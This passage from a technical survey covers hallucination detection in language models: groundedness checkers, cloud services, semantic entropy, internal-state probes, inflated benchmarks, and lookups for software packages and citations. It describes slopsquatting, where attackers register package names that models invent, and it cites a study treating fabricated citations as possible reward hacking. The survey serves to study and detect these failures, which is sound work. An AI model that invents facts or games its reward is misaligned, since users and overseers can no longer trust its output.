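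Claims that aren't in the document tend to score close to zero, where a tiny difference in score can decide whether the answer passes. If nine claims in an answer score 0.9 and an invented detail scores 0.02, *H* is 0.38 and the answer passes. If the invented detail scores −0.02 instead, *H* is 1 and the answer fails.

On a set of news summaries, comparing the whole summary with the whole article caught 52% of the unfaithful ones. HallDetect, using the same classifier, caught 96% to 100%, depending on which language model extracted the claims, but its precision was 58% to 64%, compared with 83% for the whole-article comparison. On summaries of dialogues, its precision was at most 22%, so at least 78% of its flags were wrong. Some false alarms occur because HallDetect splits the document into pieces. A piece that begins "He voted against it" can seem to contradict a claim about someone else,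 and one such piece out of 31 is enough for HallDetect to flag the claim.

Oukelmoun and colleagues both split the answer and cut up the document, but didn't test each change on its own, so either could account for the higher recall. Other evidence suggests that splitting individual sentences into single facts adds little. When Tang and colleagues did this, GPT-4's balanced accuracy rose by 0.3 points and their own best model's fell by 1.4, while the cost of checking rose two- to fourfold. Splitting a multi-sentence summary into sentences seems more useful. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) examined 15 news summaries that their system judged correctly but one of its component models, working alone, misjudged. In eight of them, the difference came from reading the summary one sentence at a time.

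### Small checkers and large judges

MiniCheck is one of several small models built for this task, as is the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) from Vectara, a company that sells retrieval systems. *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (Sardana, 2025) compares HHEM with other checkers that take a question, the retrieved documents and an answer, and return a score from 0 to 1. IBM's Granite Guardian also checks whether the documents support an answer, and it checks for harmful content as well.

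Vectara has used HHEM since 2023 to rank language models by how often they add unsupported material, as Tamber, Bao and colleagues report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*. Hobbs and Hinson report that in October 2026 the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates from 6.5% to 19.2%, while GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%. These rates include HHEM's own mistakes, so a gap of one or two percentage points between models means little.

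Some detectors process the documents and the answer together and estimate the probability that each word or fragment of the answer is unsupported. They need no separate step to extract claims. LettuceDetect, which Kovács and Recski released in 2025, and part of HaluGate, a system for checking answers at run time, work this way. Developers can train such detectors on RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked the exact unsupported words in models' answers. In the sample answer about Pennsylvania, a detector of this kind could highlight "203" without flagging the rest of the sentence.

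The alternative to all of these is to use a large general-purpose model as a judge, giving it the document and the claim and asking for a verdict. The main benchmark for comparing the two approaches is LLM-AggreFact, which Tang and colleagues introduced with MiniCheck. It now contains 29,320 human-labeled test claims from 11 datasets, and its main score is the balanced accuracy averaged across the datasets. The table combines leaderboard scores from November 2026 with results from Hobbs and Hinson and from *ThinknCheck* (2026), which introduced a small checker that writes out its reasoning before its verdict.

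| Checker | Type | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | Combination of three models | 79.5% |
| nimble-v4-max | Decision model, 27 billion parameters | 79.5% |
| Clef | Decision model, 27 billion parameters | 79.0% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | Decision model | 78.7% |
| ThinknCheck | Specialized checker, 1 billion parameters | 78.1% |
| MiniCheck-7B | Specialized checker, 7 billion parameters | 77.4% |
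| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General model as judge | 77.2% |
| GPT-4o | General model as judge | 75.9% |

Decision models, which several companies released in 2026, answer a closed question with a probability, without writing text. They hold the top five places on the public leaderboard. GauntletScore, which Hobbs and Hinson's company sells, checks each claim with two decision models and consults a general-purpose frontier model unless both are confident that the document supports the claim. Its score has a 95% confidence interval of 78.5% to 80.5%, so it is tied with the best single models. The general models in the table date from 2024, but newer ones don't seem to do much better. On a sample of 2,992 claims, GauntletScore's frontier model scored 79.6% alone, compared with 80.0% for the full system.

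Two checkers with the same balanced accuracy can make very different mistakes. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, do Rosario and Atef (2026) gave 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact to Jev and to GPT-6 Astra. Jev's balanced accuracy was 73.3% and Astra's was 73.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. Jev cost about 5 cents per thousand claims, 187 times less than Astra's $8.93. But Jev approved 23% of the unsupported claims, and Astra approved 14%. Astra answered with just a label and usually no reasoning, so a prompt that invited it to reason might have widened the gap. Hobbs and Hinson found the same pattern in their sample. The frontier model caught 80% of unsupported claims and the two decision models caught 67% to 68%, but the decision models wrongly rejected fewer supported claims.

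On the full benchmark, GauntletScore caught 77% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 18% of supported ones. If 5% of claims were unsupported, only 18% of the claims it flagged would actually be unsupported.

Long documents are still difficult to check against. One of the 11 datasets pairs full news articles with summaries of several sentences, and 57 of these summaries are unsupported. One decision model caught 21 of the 57, and GauntletScore caught 33. The errors that only GauntletScore caught were mostly single wrong details in otherwise accurate summaries, such as a wrong time or two sides swapped.

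Small models also have an advantage when annotators follow habits that a prompt doesn't describe. In *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection*, Schopf, Vladika and colleagues (2025) won a contest on claims from an academic research assistant by having three small classifiers vote. Their F1 score was 0.60, compared with 0.49 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.43 for GPT-4o as prompted judges. The test contained only claims on which a human expert and a language model had first disagreed, and the final labels were inconsistent. For example, annotators sometimes labeled a missing detail a contradiction and sometimes unverifiable. Training on similar labels taught the small models some of these habits, so the result is weaker evidence of how well they recognize support in general.

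### Services from cloud providers

Amazon and Microsoft sell groundedness checks on their cloud platforms. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes Amazon's check, and Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* and *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* describe Microsoft's.

| | Amazon Bedrock | Azure AI Content Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum source text | 100,000 characters | 55,000 characters |
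| Maximum answer | 5,000 characters | 7,500 characters |
| Question | Up to 1,000 characters | Up to 7,500 characters, at least three words |
| Result | Scores for grounding and relevance | Grounded or ungrounded, with optional explanation and correction |
| Languages | English, French and Spanish in the basic tier | English |

Bedrock's relevance score measures whether the answer addresses the question. If the source states the capitals of the UK and Japan and the user asks for Japan's, "The capital of Japan is London" should get a low grounding score, and "The capital of UK is London" should get a low relevance score. The customer sets a minimum between 0 and 0.99 for each score and chooses whether Bedrock blocks an answer that scores below a minimum or only reports it.

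The basic tier, Classic, does not support conversational uses and lowers the grounding score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences. The Standard tier accepts reasoning and conversational phrasing. The two tiers can score the same answer differently, so AWS tells customers to test their thresholds again if they switch. When an application shows an answer while the model is still writing it, the user may see an irrelevant answer before Bedrock marks it. Text that a customer labels only as a source skips Bedrock's other filters, such as those for harmful content and personal data.

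Azure's service was still in preview in December 2025. Customers choose a medical or general setting and specify whether the text is a summary or an answer to a question. The service returns only a verdict in its fast mode and adds an explanation in a slower one. Its correction feature rewrites ungrounded text to match the source. The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool* reports that Microsoft promises the feature will align text better with the source documents but does not guarantee accuracy.

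A checking tool can fail on texts shorter than its documented limit. In March 2025, a customer posting as J C reported in *Groundedness Detection Character Limit Documentation/API Discrepancy* that Azure's check flagged an ungrounded text of 750 characters but passed one of 751. The service returned an error message only above the official limit of 7,500, so a customer who relied on the documentation would have assumed the longer text was grounded. Testing the tool with a known error in texts of different lengths would reveal this kind of failure.

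Google's equivalent, the check grounding API, takes an answer and up to 200 source passages and returns a support score from 0 to 1, with citations for individual claims, according to Google's 2025 documentation. Guardrails AI's *AI Guardrails Index* tested it on 693 examples and scored it 0.50, compared with 0.63 for HHEM, 0.65 for Azure, 0.75 for MiniCheck and 0.77 for Guardrails AI's own product. The ranking deserves little weight because Guardrails AI sells the top-ranked product, and the undated results may describe old versions of the others.

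### When the document is wrong

All of these checkers treat the supplied documents as the standard. Suppose a retrieval system had given the chatbot a 2021 web page that names Tom Wolf as governor of Pennsylvania and lists 203 representatives and 50 senators. A groundedness checker that made no mistakes would judge the sample answer like this:

| Claim | Truth | Supplied page | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
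| The capital is Harrisburg | Correct | Does not mention the capital | Flagged |
| The governor is Tom Wolf | Outdated | Names Wolf as governor | Passed |
| The General Assembly has 203 members | Fabricated | Lists 203 representatives and 50 senators | Flagged |
| The 2021 Keystone Statehouse Census gives that number | Fabricated | Mentions no such report | Flagged |

The checker catches both fabricated claims, but it also rejects the only correct claim, because the page does not support it, and approves the outdated claim about Wolf. Raising the threshold would not catch the outdated claim, because the page fully supports it.

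If the chatbot had ignored the page and correctly named Josh Shapiro, HallDetect would find a contradiction and flag the whole answer. A correction feature could do more harm by replacing Shapiro with Wolf. In an example from Microsoft's documentation, a user asks for the current interest rate, the answer is 5%, and the source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%." The service changes the answer to "The interest rate is 4.5%", which drops the date. If the rate had risen to 5% since July 2024, the correction would have turned a true answer into an outdated one. Microsoft advises customers to keep their sources up to date, but neither its check nor Amazon's has an input for a document's date.

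## Reading signs of error from the model itself

A detector can also look for signs of error in the model that wrote the answer, without consulting a search engine or reference document. Researchers use three signals: the probabilities the model assigned to its words, the agreement among several of its answers to the same question, and patterns in its internal activations.

### Token probability

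A model has to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or word fragment) anyway, so a detector that can read these numbers gets them almost for free. One common measure is perplexity, the inverse of the probability that the model gave to the token it chose, *t*ᵢ. Another is entropy, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over all tokens *v*:

*PPL*ᵢ = 1 / *p*(*t*ᵢ)

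*H*ᵢ = −Σ *p*(*v*) ln *p*(*v*)

Suppose that after "The General Assembly has", a model gives "203" a probability of 0.6 and "253" a probability of 0.4. If it writes "203", the perplexity is 1.7 and the entropy is 0.67 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). If it had given "203" a probability of 0.99, the perplexity would be 1.01 and the entropy would be 0.06 nats.

Token probabilities reflect uncertainty about wording as well as about facts. A model may split probability between opening with "Harrisburg" and "The capital", although both openings lead to the same answer. It can also give a false token a high probability. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on questions that invite popular misconceptions. The average log-probabilities of its true and false answers differed by less than 0.01 nats, and the AUROC for telling them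 apart was at most 0.54, close to guessing.

Entropy detects errors better in short trivia answers than in long ones. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.84 on trivia and 0.71 on long answers for the same model. The trivia test was easier than real use because it included only questions that the model had answered correctly in all five attempts or wrongly in all five.

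### Agreement among repeated answers

Most chatbots pick each token partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently each time. If a model has learned a fact well, its answers tend to agree, and if it is guessing, the details tend to vary. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced in 2023, turns this into a detector that needs only the model's text. It asks the question again several times and compares each sentence of the original answer with each new answer. One version uses an entailment classifier, with the new answers in place of documents. For a sentence *s* and *N* new answers *y*ⱼ, the score is

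*Score*(*s*) = (1/*N*) Σ *P*(contradicts | *y*ⱼ, *s*) / [*P*(entails | *y*ⱼ, *s*) + *P*(contradicts | *y*ⱼ, *s*)]

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed in *Nature* in 2024, deals with the problem of wording by grouping answers according to meaning. A language model or classifier compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same cluster if each entails the other. "Josh Shapiro" and "It's Governor Shapiro" would share a cluster, and "Tom Wolf" would start another. If *p*(*c*) is the share of answers in cluster *c*, the semantic entropy is

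*H* = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*)

For ten answers that fall into clusters of 5, 3 and 2, this gives

*H* = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03 nats

Ten answers with ten different meanings give the maximum, 2.30. Ten identical answers give 0, even if all of them are wrong.

Models often repeat the same error. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, sorted models' errors by testing separately what each model could recall and by repeating the questions. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, 47.6% of errors were "wrong knowledge", where the model had settled on a false answer. (A fact that has changed since training can produce the same steady error.) Another 37.4% came from gaps in the model's knowledge, where repeated answers are more likely to vary. With Llama-3.1-8B, SelfCheckGPT had an AUROC of 0.75 on these questions and semantic entropy 0.71, while the best of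 three probes reached 0.87. On school mathematics problems, SelfCheckGPT came closer to the best probe, at 0.79 against 0.81, but semantic entropy fell to 0.50.

Long answers need a different procedure, because two long answers rarely have the same meaning throughout. Farquhar and colleagues split the answer into claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and measure the semantic entropy of new answers to those questions. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with several alternatives. The simplest is to ask the model the original question again several times and average the probability that each new answer entails the claim. This simple method matched or beat the more complex ones.

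The choice between checking for missing support and checking for contradiction matters most for invented details. If nine new answers about Pennsylvania leave out the Keystone Statehouse Census, they neither support nor contradict the claim about it. A detector that requires the new answers to entail the claim will flag it, while one that looks only for contradictions will pass it. But the detector that requires entailment will also flag true details that the new answers happen to omit.

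Checking for errors by generating repeated answers is slow. Badu (2026), in *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)*, measured 24 milliseconds per token for a model on its own and 121 with five-sample semantic entropy. A detector that read the model's activations during the original answer added only 0.3 milliseconds.

Another option, which takes less compute, is to ask the model whether a sentence it wrote contains a hallucination. Obeso and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.89 this way on trivia, but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers, and training the models for the task barely helped.

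### A probe for names, dates and citations

As a model processes text, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers, and each hidden state contains 8,192 numbers. A probe is a small classifier that takes hidden states as input and estimates the probability of an error. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained an early probe, SAPLMA, on statements labeled true or false.

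Unlike the other two signals, probes usually learn from labeled errors, and there is a theoretical argument for using such labels. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that a detector trained only on correct statements faces a problem as hard as identifying a formal language from examples, which is impossible for many collections of languages. Adding labeled incorrect statements makes reliable detection possible in principle. The proof does not establish how many examples a real detector needs.

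Obeso and colleagues built a probe that scores each token as the model writes it. It looks for false entities, such as names, places, dates, quantities and citations. An entity occupies a definite stretch of text, so the probe can flag it at once, whereas a claim may not be clear until the end of the sentence.

To provide training examples, five open models wrote long answers on subjects such as medicine, law and the lives of famous people. Claude 4 Sonnet, using web search, then marked the entities in each answer and labeled them "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The last two labels counted as hallucinated. With some trivia answers added, the training set for the main experiments had about 25,000 examples.

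The basic probe is linear. For the hidden state **h**ᵢ of token *i*, it computes

*p*ᵢ = σ(**w** · **h**ᵢ + *b*)

Here **w** contains one learned weight for each number in the hidden state, *b* is a learned constant, and σ converts the result to a probability. The hidden state comes from a layer about 95% of the way through the model.

A label covers a whole entity, but the error may lie in one token. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. The training loss therefore has two parts:

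*L* = (1 − ω) Σᵢ *a*ᵢ *BCE*(*y*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ) + ω Σₛ *BCE*(*y*ₛ, max over *i* in *s* of *p*ᵢ)

*BCE*, or binary cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gave to the correct label *y*. The first sum covers every token, and the weight *a*ᵢ is 10 inside an entity and 1 elsewhere. The second sum covers each entity *s* and uses only its highest-scoring token.

Suppose the probe gives "born" a score of 0.05 and "02" a score of 0.9. With the weight of 10, the first sum includes a penalty of about 30 for "born", although nothing is wrong with that word. The second sum uses only the highest score, 0.9, and adds 0.11. For a correct entity, the second sum is small only if every token has a low score. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from all tokens and then concentrates on the highest-scoring token in each entity.

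A second version also trains LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights inside the model's layers. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Test | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

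The training set included no mathematics problems, so the probes must respond to something broader than false names and dates. At a 10% false alarm rate on long factual answers, the LoRA probe detected 72% of the labeled errors, the linear probe 65% and semantic entropy 39%.

The main comparison, 0.90 against 0.71, uses the LoRA probe. Unlike a linear probe, which leaves the model unchanged, the LoRA probe has adapters that can change what the model writes. On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the default training setting lowered the score on a general knowledge test from 71% to 67%, and an AI judge preferred the altered model's answers only 34% of the time. A strong penalty for departing from the original model's output fixed both problems and lowered the AUROC only from 0.894 to 0.890.

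Probes also worked on other models' text. Obeso and colleagues ran one model's answers through a second model with a probe attached, and the probe's AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its score on the second model's own answers. Probes transferred better from long answers to trivia than from trivia to long answers. On trivia, probes trained only on long answers scored within 0.05 of those trained on trivia, but on long answers, probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 lower than those trained on long answers.

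### How far to trust the labels

The AUROC of 0.90 measures agreement with Claude's labels, which contain mistakes. Obeso and colleagues had a person independently check 50 marked entities, and that person agreed with Claude on 84% of them, though with so few items the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 92%. The researchers also planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities.

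Claude had failed to mark any of the missed errors as entities. The main test evaluates only marked entities, so it excludes these errors, and the 72% recall is a share of the errors that Claude found.

The false alarms have a larger effect. If 200 of 1,000 entities were wrong, Claude would, at the audited rates, label 161 of them as hallucinated, along with 126 correct entities. A perfect detector of false statements would score those 126 no higher than other correct entities, so its AUROC against these labels would be only about 0.78. If half of the entities were wrong, the AUROC would be 0.92.

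A probe that scores 0.90 may therefore have learned some of Claude's labeling habits as well as signs of real error. Claude's instructions were to be skeptical of obscure claims and not to guess, so a probe could score higher by treating obscurity as a sign of falsehood. Random labeling mistakes would instead make a good probe look worse than it is. The audit can't show which effect is larger. It also used edited encyclopedia text, where labeling error rates may differ from those on the models' own answers.

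Relabeling 224 answers with Claude Opus 4 raised the AUROC by about 0.01, but a model related to the original annotator could easily make the same mistakes. In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) trained a more flexible, non-linear probe on labels from the same process. It reached 0.95 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.90 for a linear probe. Some of that gain could also come from fitting the annotator's errors more closely.

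### Stopping an answer when the score is high

A probe scores tokens as the model writes them, so a system can act on a score before the user sees a false answer. Obeso and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Whenever a token's score exceeded 0.5, the system stopped the answer and replaced it with a statement such as "I don't know".

For Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, while the share it attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%. Per 1,000 questions, those rates work out as follows:

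| | Without the probe | With the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 212 | 96 |
| Wrong answers | 549 | 95 |
| No answer | 239 | 809 |

The probe removed 83% of the wrong answers but also 55% of the correct ones, and about half of the remaining answers were still wrong. Obeso and colleagues considered this impractical for products whose users expect both accuracy and helpfulness. A system could instead run a web search when the score is high, which would take longer but not discard correct answers. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probe scores as a reward during training.

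### Inflated scores

To test a detector, researchers first need to know which answers are wrong. Many studies have decided this with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap between a model's answer and a reference answer. It finds the longest sequence of words the two share, then combines the proportions of the model's answer and the reference that this sequence covers into one score. Studies often count an answer that scores below 0.3 as a hallucination.

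If the reference is "Harrisburg", the correct answer "The capital of Pennsylvania is Harrisburg" matches one word out of six and scores 0.29, so it counts as a hallucination. If the reference is "Tom Wolf", the wrong answer "Tom Ridge" scores 0.5 and counts as correct.

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski et al., EMNLP 2025) compared two ways of judging whether an answer is correct, ROUGE-L and GPT-4o-mini. People reviewed 200 answers, chosen to include many on which the two methods disagreed. The reviewers agreed with 40% of ROUGE-L's hallucination labels and 74% of GPT-4o-mini's. Each method flagged 96% of the answers that the reviewers considered wrong.

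They then rescored several detectors on three sets of questions. The table shows average AUROCs for two open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The EigenScore detector measures how much hidden states vary among repeated answers.

| Detector | Llama, by ROUGE-L | Llama, by judge | Mistral, by ROUGE-L | Mistral, by judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
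| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |

ROUGE-L clearly overstated the performance of all three detectors on Mistral, but on Llama it clearly overstated only EigenScore's. Semantic entropy was least affected. The paper's most quoted figure, a drop of 45.9%, is for perplexity on one set of questions, where the AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. Janiak and colleagues divided the difference by the lower score. Dividing by the original score, as is usual, gives a drop of 31%.

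Answer length explains much of the inflation. Long answers get low ROUGE-L scores even when they are correct, so a detector that responds only to length will seem to find hallucinations. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Answers that the judge labeled wrong also tended to be longer. When the prompt included five example answers, the average length of several sampled answers gave AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.71, not far below semantic entropy's 0.77 and 0.73.

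The objection to ROUGE-L does not apply to Obeso and colleagues' main results, because they took their labels from web searches and scored entities instead of whole answers. Length could still affect those results, because Claude sometimes marked a whole phrase when it could not trace an error to one name or date, and a long phrase has more chances to contain a high-scoring token.

### Probes on unfamiliar tests

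Hussain and Kantarcioglu found another source of inflated scores when they ran 22 detectors on six test sets. In four of the sets, the prompt already contained both a correct and a false answer. On one of these, HaluEval, a program that only compared the wording of the two answers reached an AUROC of 0.98. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe scored 0.96 there, but 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) reports a larger drop in a small pilot, where a pattern learned from ready-made pairs of true and false answers had an AUROC of 0.94 on such pairs and 0.48 on text the model generated.

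Supervised probes did best where the prompt did not contain the answers. On HaluBench, which covers questions from several fields, SAPLMA averaged 0.88 across twelve open models, compared with 0.56 for SelfCheckGPT. The wording comparison, a crude method, scored 0.77, so the probes' lead over it was much smaller.

Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, add the word "True" or "False" after an answer and train a probe to recognize whether that word is right. A correct answer followed by "True" and a wrong one followed by "False" get one label, and the other two combinations get the opposite label. Correct and wrong answers each appear equally often with both labels, so the probe can't predict the label from an answer's length or style alone.

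The probes were trained on TriviaQA and tested on other questions without retraining. With Gemma-2-2b, a conventional probe's AUROC fell from 0.77 on TriviaQA to 0.54 on PopQA, which asks about less well-known people and things. The new probe's AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.65. Across three small models, the new probe scored 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval (without the supplied answers) and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA. The labels helped in five of six comparisons, but an AUROC of 0.57 is still close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

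### Checking closed models from outside

Only the developers of closed models, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, can attach probes to them, because the companies do not release the models' weights or hidden states. Outsiders therefore can't repeat a developer's probe experiments to check its claims. They can see token probabilities only if the service returns them. SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy still work, because repeated sampling needs only text, but the customer pays for every additional answer.

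If the hidden states of the model that wrote a text are unavailable, a detector can run the finished text through an open model and probe that model instead. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) uses such an "observer" to check answers against supplied documents. The observer processes the documents, the question and the answer but generates no text. The probe then averages the observer's hidden states over the answer's tokens and estimates the probability that the answer contains unsupported material. Trained on 15,090 answers labeled by people, the probe had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.89 on RAGTruth with four different observers. Prompting the same observers for a verdict gave AUROCs of 0.42 to 0.73.

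Hussain and Kantarcioglu had found that almost every detector, including supervised probes, performed close to chance on the same benchmark. They used only 500 of its examples, 400 of them for training, which may explain much of the gap. Rathmayr and colleagues also had to limit the number of values their probe could use to stop it from memorizing the training answers.

The observer method has two weaknesses for the best closed models. First, these models make fewer errors, and the probe's F1 score was lower where errors were rarer. On answers from the two models with error rates near 10%, it was about 0.40 at the default threshold, compared with 0.74 to 0.76 across all six models. Second, the method tests whether answers are grounded in documents that the observer is given. To judge truth without documents, the observer must have learned the relevant facts itself. In Obeso and colleagues'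 transfer tests, every probe did worse on text from larger models than on text from smaller ones, perhaps because the larger models' text contained correct facts that the smaller observers had never learned.

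## Claims that a lookup can settle

Some claims can be checked exactly against a register or a rule. For example, a program can look up a package name in a registry or recompute a sum. The check can still go wrong if the program extracts the wrong name or number, or if the register is incomplete. The check also confirms only a narrow fact, such as that a court case exists, when the reader may need to know what the court decided.

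### Software packages

Programmers install packages of ready-made code from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Code written by a language model often names packages to install, and some of them don't exist. Anyone with an email address can register a name on either registry, and neither reviews first-time uploads, so an attacker can register an invented name and upload malicious code under it. Anyone who follows the model's suggestion then installs that code. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

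In a 2025 USENIX Security paper, Spracklen and colleagues measured how often models invent software packages. They had 16 models from 2023 and 2024 write 576,000 code samples. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of their package references, and open models invented 21.7%. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models and collected 199,840 answers. These models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of their package references. The only open model, DeepSeek V3.2, was within the range of the others at 4.8%, but the best rate was no better than GPT-4 Turbo's in the earlier study. The newer models' true rates may be higher, because the prompts have been public since January 2025 and the models may have trained on them.

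Churilov queried each registry in two ways and counted a name as absent only if both methods found nothing in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. For names that existed, he compared the package's creation date with the time of the model's answer, so that a name registered after the answer still counted as invented.

The largest source of false alarms was Python packages whose import name differs from the package name. For example, `import cv2` is correct code, but the package is called `opencv-python`. Earlier versions of Churilov's study counted such names as invented. Correcting this and some smaller errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Modules that come with Python cause a similar problem because they need no package. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, and recognizing these modules reduced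 its measured rate for Python from 32.3% to 24.7%.

A pass proves only that the registry lists the name at the time of the check, not that the package is safe. If an attacker registers an invented name, the lookup stops flagging it just as it becomes dangerous. Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 names that Churilov's models invented, at least one of them with malware. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had hosted malware that the registries later removed.

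Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, follow the PyPI lookup with a classifier that assesses the package using its name and registry data. *PackMonitor* (2026) checks names while the model is still writing. Because valid names form a finite list, a system can ensure that the model writes only names on that list, but any malicious package on it will still pass. A model can also choose an unsafe version of a genuine package, a risk that *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) examines.

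### Deprecated functions

Code can go out of date much as a claim can. When developers want to retire a function, they usually deprecate it first, which means that it still works but programmers should stop using it. They may then remove it in a later version. The developers of pandas, a Python library for working with tables, deprecated the tables' `append` function in 2022 and removed it in 2023, so code that calls it fails with current versions.

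A checker lists the function calls in the generated code, identifies the library and version behind each one, and looks up the call in that library's version history. *A Systematic Study of Deprecated Android API Usage Updates* (2026) uses 156 records of deprecated Android calls. Each gives the call, the Android version that deprecated it, the recommended replacement and the surrounding code.

The library can be hard to identify from the code. Ordinary Python lists also have an `append` function, which is not deprecated. To judge `x.append(y)`, a checker has to determine whether `x` is a list or a pandas table, and Python code often doesn't specify the type. A checker that matched only the function's name would flag a lot of correct code.

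Deprecated functions still work, so running the code doesn't replace the lookup. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) tested models on tasks that they could solve with either a current or a deprecated function. When updating old code, the best method succeeded on 80.5% of tasks if deprecated functions were allowed and 50.0% if they were not. The tasks all offered a deprecated option, so the gap would probably be smaller in everyday programming. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites an earlier study of eight Python libraries in which 25% to 38% of usage was deprecated.

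Once a checker finds a deprecated call, a program can sometimes fix it. ReplaceAPI, a method described in *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025), substitutes the recommended function after the model finishes writing. This is simple if the new function takes the same inputs. The replacement for pandas' `append` takes a list of tables instead, so the program has to rewrite the whole call.

A pass shows that the functions exist and are not deprecated in the version the checker assumed. If the user has an older version, functions added since then will fail. A pass also does not show whether the program does what the user wanted.

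### References and court citations

To check a reference, a program extracts its title, authors and any identifier, such as a DOI (a permanent code for a publication), and searches for them in an index of publications. Small differences in spelling and punctuation are common, so most checkers accept a close match. *HalluCiteChecker* (2026) counts the single-character edits needed to turn one title into the other and scores their similarity as

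*Similarity* = 1 − edits / length of the longer title

A checker that accepts a title similarity score of 0.9 can match a 60-character title that has five wrong characters. A title alone is weak evidence that a reference is real, because a model can attach invented authors to a plausible or even genuine title. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) tested a checker on invented references from accepted conference papers and found that the most common giveaway was authors who matched no real publication.

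Invented references have become more common in published research. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from four large collections of papers. They used the failure rate before chatbots as a baseline, because some real references always fail to match, and attributed the later increase to invented references. They estimated that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025, projecting the last four months from the trend up to August. The method estimates the total but can't identify which unmatched references are invented. About 79% of the nonexistent references submitted to the preprint server arXiv got past its moderators.

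An audit in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues identified individual fabricated references. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports that the audit found them in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Some may come from deliberate fraud, with no language model involved.

Badalova and Mayr also tested five free checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had verified each reference by hand and found problems in 33, including wrong details and invented works.

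| Checker | Problem references flagged (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 (97%) | 36 (51%) |
| CheckIfExist | 31 (94%) | 34 (48%) |
| Hallucinator | 29 (88%) | 28 (39%) |
| HalRef | 24 (73%) | 53 (75%) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 (55%) | 20 (28%) |

The false alarms came from badly extracted references, gaps in the indexes and incomplete records. They matter more in ordinary papers, where invented references are rare. In August 2025, an estimated 4 in 1,000 references on arXiv were invented. If RefChecker performed there as it did in the test, it would flag nearly all of those 4, along with about 500 genuine references. The false alarm rates are rough because they come from only three documents, but even at a rate of 5%, more than nine in ten flags would be wrong.

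Court citations need their own index because academic databases don't cover US case law. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) checked legal citations against CourtListener, a free collection of court records, and recorded those without a match as unverifiable rather than fabricated. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes CourtListener's lookup tool for developers, which compares every citation in a document with the more than 18 million in its collection.

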